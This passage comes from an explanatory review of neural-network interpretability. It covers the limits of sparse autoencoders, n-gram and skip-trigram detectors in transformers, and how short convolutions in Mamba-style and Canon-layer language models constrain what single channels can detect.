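Training reduces the error $\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2$ plus a penalty on the size of $\mathbf{h}$. In a convolutional layer, $\mathbf{x}$ can be the list of all the filters' outputs at one position.

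An autoencoder can have a small error and still find the wrong features. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* gives an example with three features in two units. Unit 1 holds feature 1, while unit 2 holds feature 2 minus feature 3. Feature strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8 therefore produce activations of 0.5 and 0.2. An autoencoder that is optimal by its own measure of error then assigns the features strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. It reconstructs both units perfectly, but it ranks feature 2, the strongest, below feature 1 and misses feature 3. The paper proves that autoencoders generally fail in this way unless the true features are so rare that hardly any two occur together. This fits the poor recovery that Korznikov and colleagues found in their artificial test.

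A feature may also be irrelevant to the question being studied. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) tested which of the 512 most active features, out of 32,768 from a small language model, helped predict whether a movie review was positive. The test compared them with artificial copies that kept the features' correlations with one another but had no link to the labels. Only 129 features passed at a target false discovery rate of 10%.

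Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations doesn't follow, because a feature that detects dates or French words could be real but unrelated to sentiment. The test also used the reviews' labels rather than the language model's output, so even the 129 features may not affect what the model does.

Researchers have applied sparse autoencoders to several DNA models that use convolutions, including Borzoi, as described earlier. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models* (2025) extracted 8,192 features from the third layer of HyenaDNA, which is built from long convolutions, and compared them with known protein binding sites on chromosome 14. The developers of Evo 2, a much larger DNA model that combines convolutions with attention, reported features for binding sites and for the boundaries between coding and non-coding parts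 of genes. Nobody seems to have published a similar analysis of Enformer, Borzoi's predecessor.

Comparing thousands of features with hundreds of known motifs gives over a million chances for an accidental match, so these studies need strict corrections and random-network controls. *Genome-Factory* (2025), a software library that automates such comparisons, describes its autoencoder tool as an initial step rather than a fully validated method.

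Good features may also leave out important relationships. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) studied two transformers that take gene activity as input instead of DNA letters. The features reflected what biologists know about genes but revealed very little about which genes control which others.

### N-gram neurons and skip-trigrams

Standard transformers, the design behind most language models, have no sliding filters, but some of their neurons behave like n-gram detectors. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee et al., 2023) examined models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the early layers, single neurons responded to many unrelated n-grams, and several neurons were needed together to identify a particular n-gram.

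*Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) reports many detectors of single words and n-grams in the early layers of Meta's OPT models. In the largest model, more than 70% of the neurons in some of these layers never activated on a large collection of text. It is hard to explain why a layer would leave most of its neurons unused if neurons mix patterns only because the network has too few of them. The two studies examined different models, though, so they don't show mixed and unused neurons in the same layer.

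Attention can also produce unintended combinations. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described transformers with a single attention layer in terms of *skip-trigrams*, three-word patterns in which an earlier word and the current word together make some next word more likely. For example, "keep … in" makes "mind" more likely.

An attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention layer, handles such a pattern with two separate sets of weights. One determines how much "in" attends to "keep", and the other determines which next words "keep" makes more likely. Because these weights are separate, a head that has learned "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" also promotes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" (*[Review] A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*).

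The arithmetic resembles that of recombined n-grams, with products in place of sums. Let $a$ be the attention to "keep" and $o$ the boost that "keep" gives to a next word. Then

$$(a_{\text{in}}\,o_{\text{mind}})(a_{\text{at}}\,o_{\text{bay}}) = (a_{\text{in}}\,o_{\text{bay}})(a_{\text{at}}\,o_{\text{mind}})$$

If both intended boosts are at least $t$, at least one of the unintended boosts must also be at least $t$. Other heads can offset that unintended boost, just as another filter can offset a mixed filter's errors.

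However, a one-layer transformer is more than a set of skip-trigrams. Suppose it has to learn four strings: A C Q T, A D Q F, B C Q F and B D Q T. The last letter depends on the combination of the first two, so no sum of separate contributions from those two letters can predict it correctly in all four strings, as with recombined n-grams.

Two attention heads can solve this because each head divides a fixed amount of attention among the words in a text. If B is present, the first head attends to it and outputs nothing. Otherwise the head attends to C or D, and predicts T for C and F for D. The second head does the same with A in place of B, but makes the opposite predictions. A list of skip-trigrams would show C promoting T through one head and F through the other, so C would seem to have no overall effect, even though it decides the answer once the first letter is known. As with deeper convolutional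 layers, the effect of one word depends on which others are present, so one has to study the network on real inputs.

### Short convolutions in language models

Some recent language models use small convolutions again. Mamba, which replaces attention with a running memory of fixed size, applies one before each memory update. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) introduced *Canon layers*, which add similar convolutions at up to four places in each layer of a transformer or other language model.

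These filters are much simpler than those in a text classifier. At each position, a model represents a word or part of a word as a long vector, and each entry of that vector is a channel. A width-4 filter in a standard convolution over 2,048 channels has 8,192 weights. A short convolution instead gives each channel its own filter with four weights, which never combines channels. *Stuffed Mamba* (2024) writes out the formula for Mamba-2. Counting the current position as $k = 0$, it is

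$$y_{t,i} = \sum_{k=0}^{3} w_{k,i}\,x_{t-k,i}$$

where $x_{t,i}$ is the value of channel $i$ at position $t$. Early in the first layer, before information from other positions has been mixed in, this value depends only on the event at that position. Call it $g_i(v)$ for event $v$. The slot-score table for channel $i$ is then

$$T^{(i)}_{v,k} = w_{k,i}\;g_i(v)$$

Each entry is a position weight times an event weight, so every column is a multiple of the same list. (Canon layers also add the original value back, which only increases $w_{0,i}$ by 1.)

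This rules out most n-gram detectors. Slots with positive position weights all rank the events in the same order, and slots with negative weights rank them in reverse. Ties aside, only the events with the highest and lowest event weights can rank first in a slot. A single channel therefore can't have "login, open, write" as its best n-gram, because that would require three different top events. The server-log filter is impossible too, since its two columns rank the events in orders that are neither the same nor reversed.

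A channel can still record which n-gram occurred. For example, it could give open, write, login and logout the weights 0, 1, 2 and 3, then add 4 times the previous event's weight to the current event's weight. Each of the 16 possible pairs then gets a different score, from 0 to 15. Later layers can use the whole range of scores, so the channel is not just a detector of "logout, logout", the pair with the top score. A list of top examples would not show that the channel distinguishes all the pairs.

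Detectors become possible again when a later layer adds channels together. One channel could carry the server-log filter's slot-1 scores for the previous event, and another its slot-2 scores for the current event. Their sum is the original filter, mixed patterns included. The natural thing to interpret is therefore the combination of channels, and a short-convolution filter on its own may do nothing more than copy or delay a value. (Mamba also applies a non-linear function to each channel before combining them, so the scores don't always add up this simply.)

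Experiments support this description. In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) trained small models to recall pairs. Given "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", the correct output is 3. Mamba failed almost completely with no convolution or with one of width 1, which covers only the current position, but succeeded with a width of 2 or more. They then corrupted a key, such as the first C, and restored the original activations at one point in the network at a time. This showed that the convolution carries information about the key to later positions.

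In *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026) worked out a complete mechanism for the task. Half of the channels copy the current item and the other half hold the previous one, so the memory can store each value with its key. They couldn't confirm this from the filters, because the weights are mixed with those of neighbouring matrices and many different sets of weights do the same job. The shifting baselines of a slot-score table create the same kind of ambiguity. They therefore multiplied the matrices together and found that the products matched the predicted pattern almost exactly in a simplified, linear Mamba.

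Window width also limits which n-grams a model can count. Bondaschi, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025), in *From Markov to Laplace*, trained one-layer Mamba models on random sequences in which each symbol depends on the previous $k$. Predicting the next symbol requires counting runs of $k + 1$ symbols, and the models succeeded only when the window was at least that wide. In small models trained on Wikipedia text, adding the convolution lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 30.68 to 27.55 for Mamba-2 and from 29.28 to 28.67 for a transformer. The benefit seemed to shrink in deeper models, perhaps because other layers can do the same work.

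Allen-Zhu reports two results on Canon layers that count against reading their filters as learned n-gram detectors. Filters with fixed random weights noticeably improved performance, so the benefit doesn't depend on training each filter to detect something. On a task that requires following long chains of links, a model with Canon filters in only the first layer kept just a small fraction of the gain, so most of that gain comes from later layers, where no slot-score table exists.

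The gains carry over to larger models. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, transformers with 8 billion parameters scored 62.4% on the knowledge test MMLU with Canon layers and 60.6% without. The Canon models also reached the plain model's best score with about 30% less training text. They used a reduced form of position encoding too, so these gains come from the two changes combined. Allen-Zhu notes that two much larger open models, Inkling (975 billion parameters) and Marin (535 billion), have since added short convolutions.

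No published study seems to have interpreted such filters one by one in a large language model. *Towards Signal Processing In Large Language Models* (2024) comes closest, plotting the first-layer filters of an experimental language model, with widths from 3 to 31. Many are shaped like a sudden onset or a late burst. These shapes show how a filter's weights vary with position, but not which words the filter responds to. Even the sign of a burst is ambiguous in a short convolution, because reversing the signs of both the position weights and the event weights leaves every score unchanged.

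For the first layer, an analyst could compute the event weights for the whole vocabulary, group the channels by the shape of their filters, and examine how the next matrix combines the channels. For deeper layers, the analyst would need activating examples and attribution.

Some newer designs would make even the first-layer analysis harder. In *Dynamic Short Convolutions Improve Transformers* (2026), the model computes new filter weights at every position from its current input. The score of an earlier word then depends on the current word, so each channel needs a separate table for every possible current word. This problem does not arise in Mamba-3 and Raven, two recent successors to Mamba-style models, which the paper notes no longer use short convolutions.
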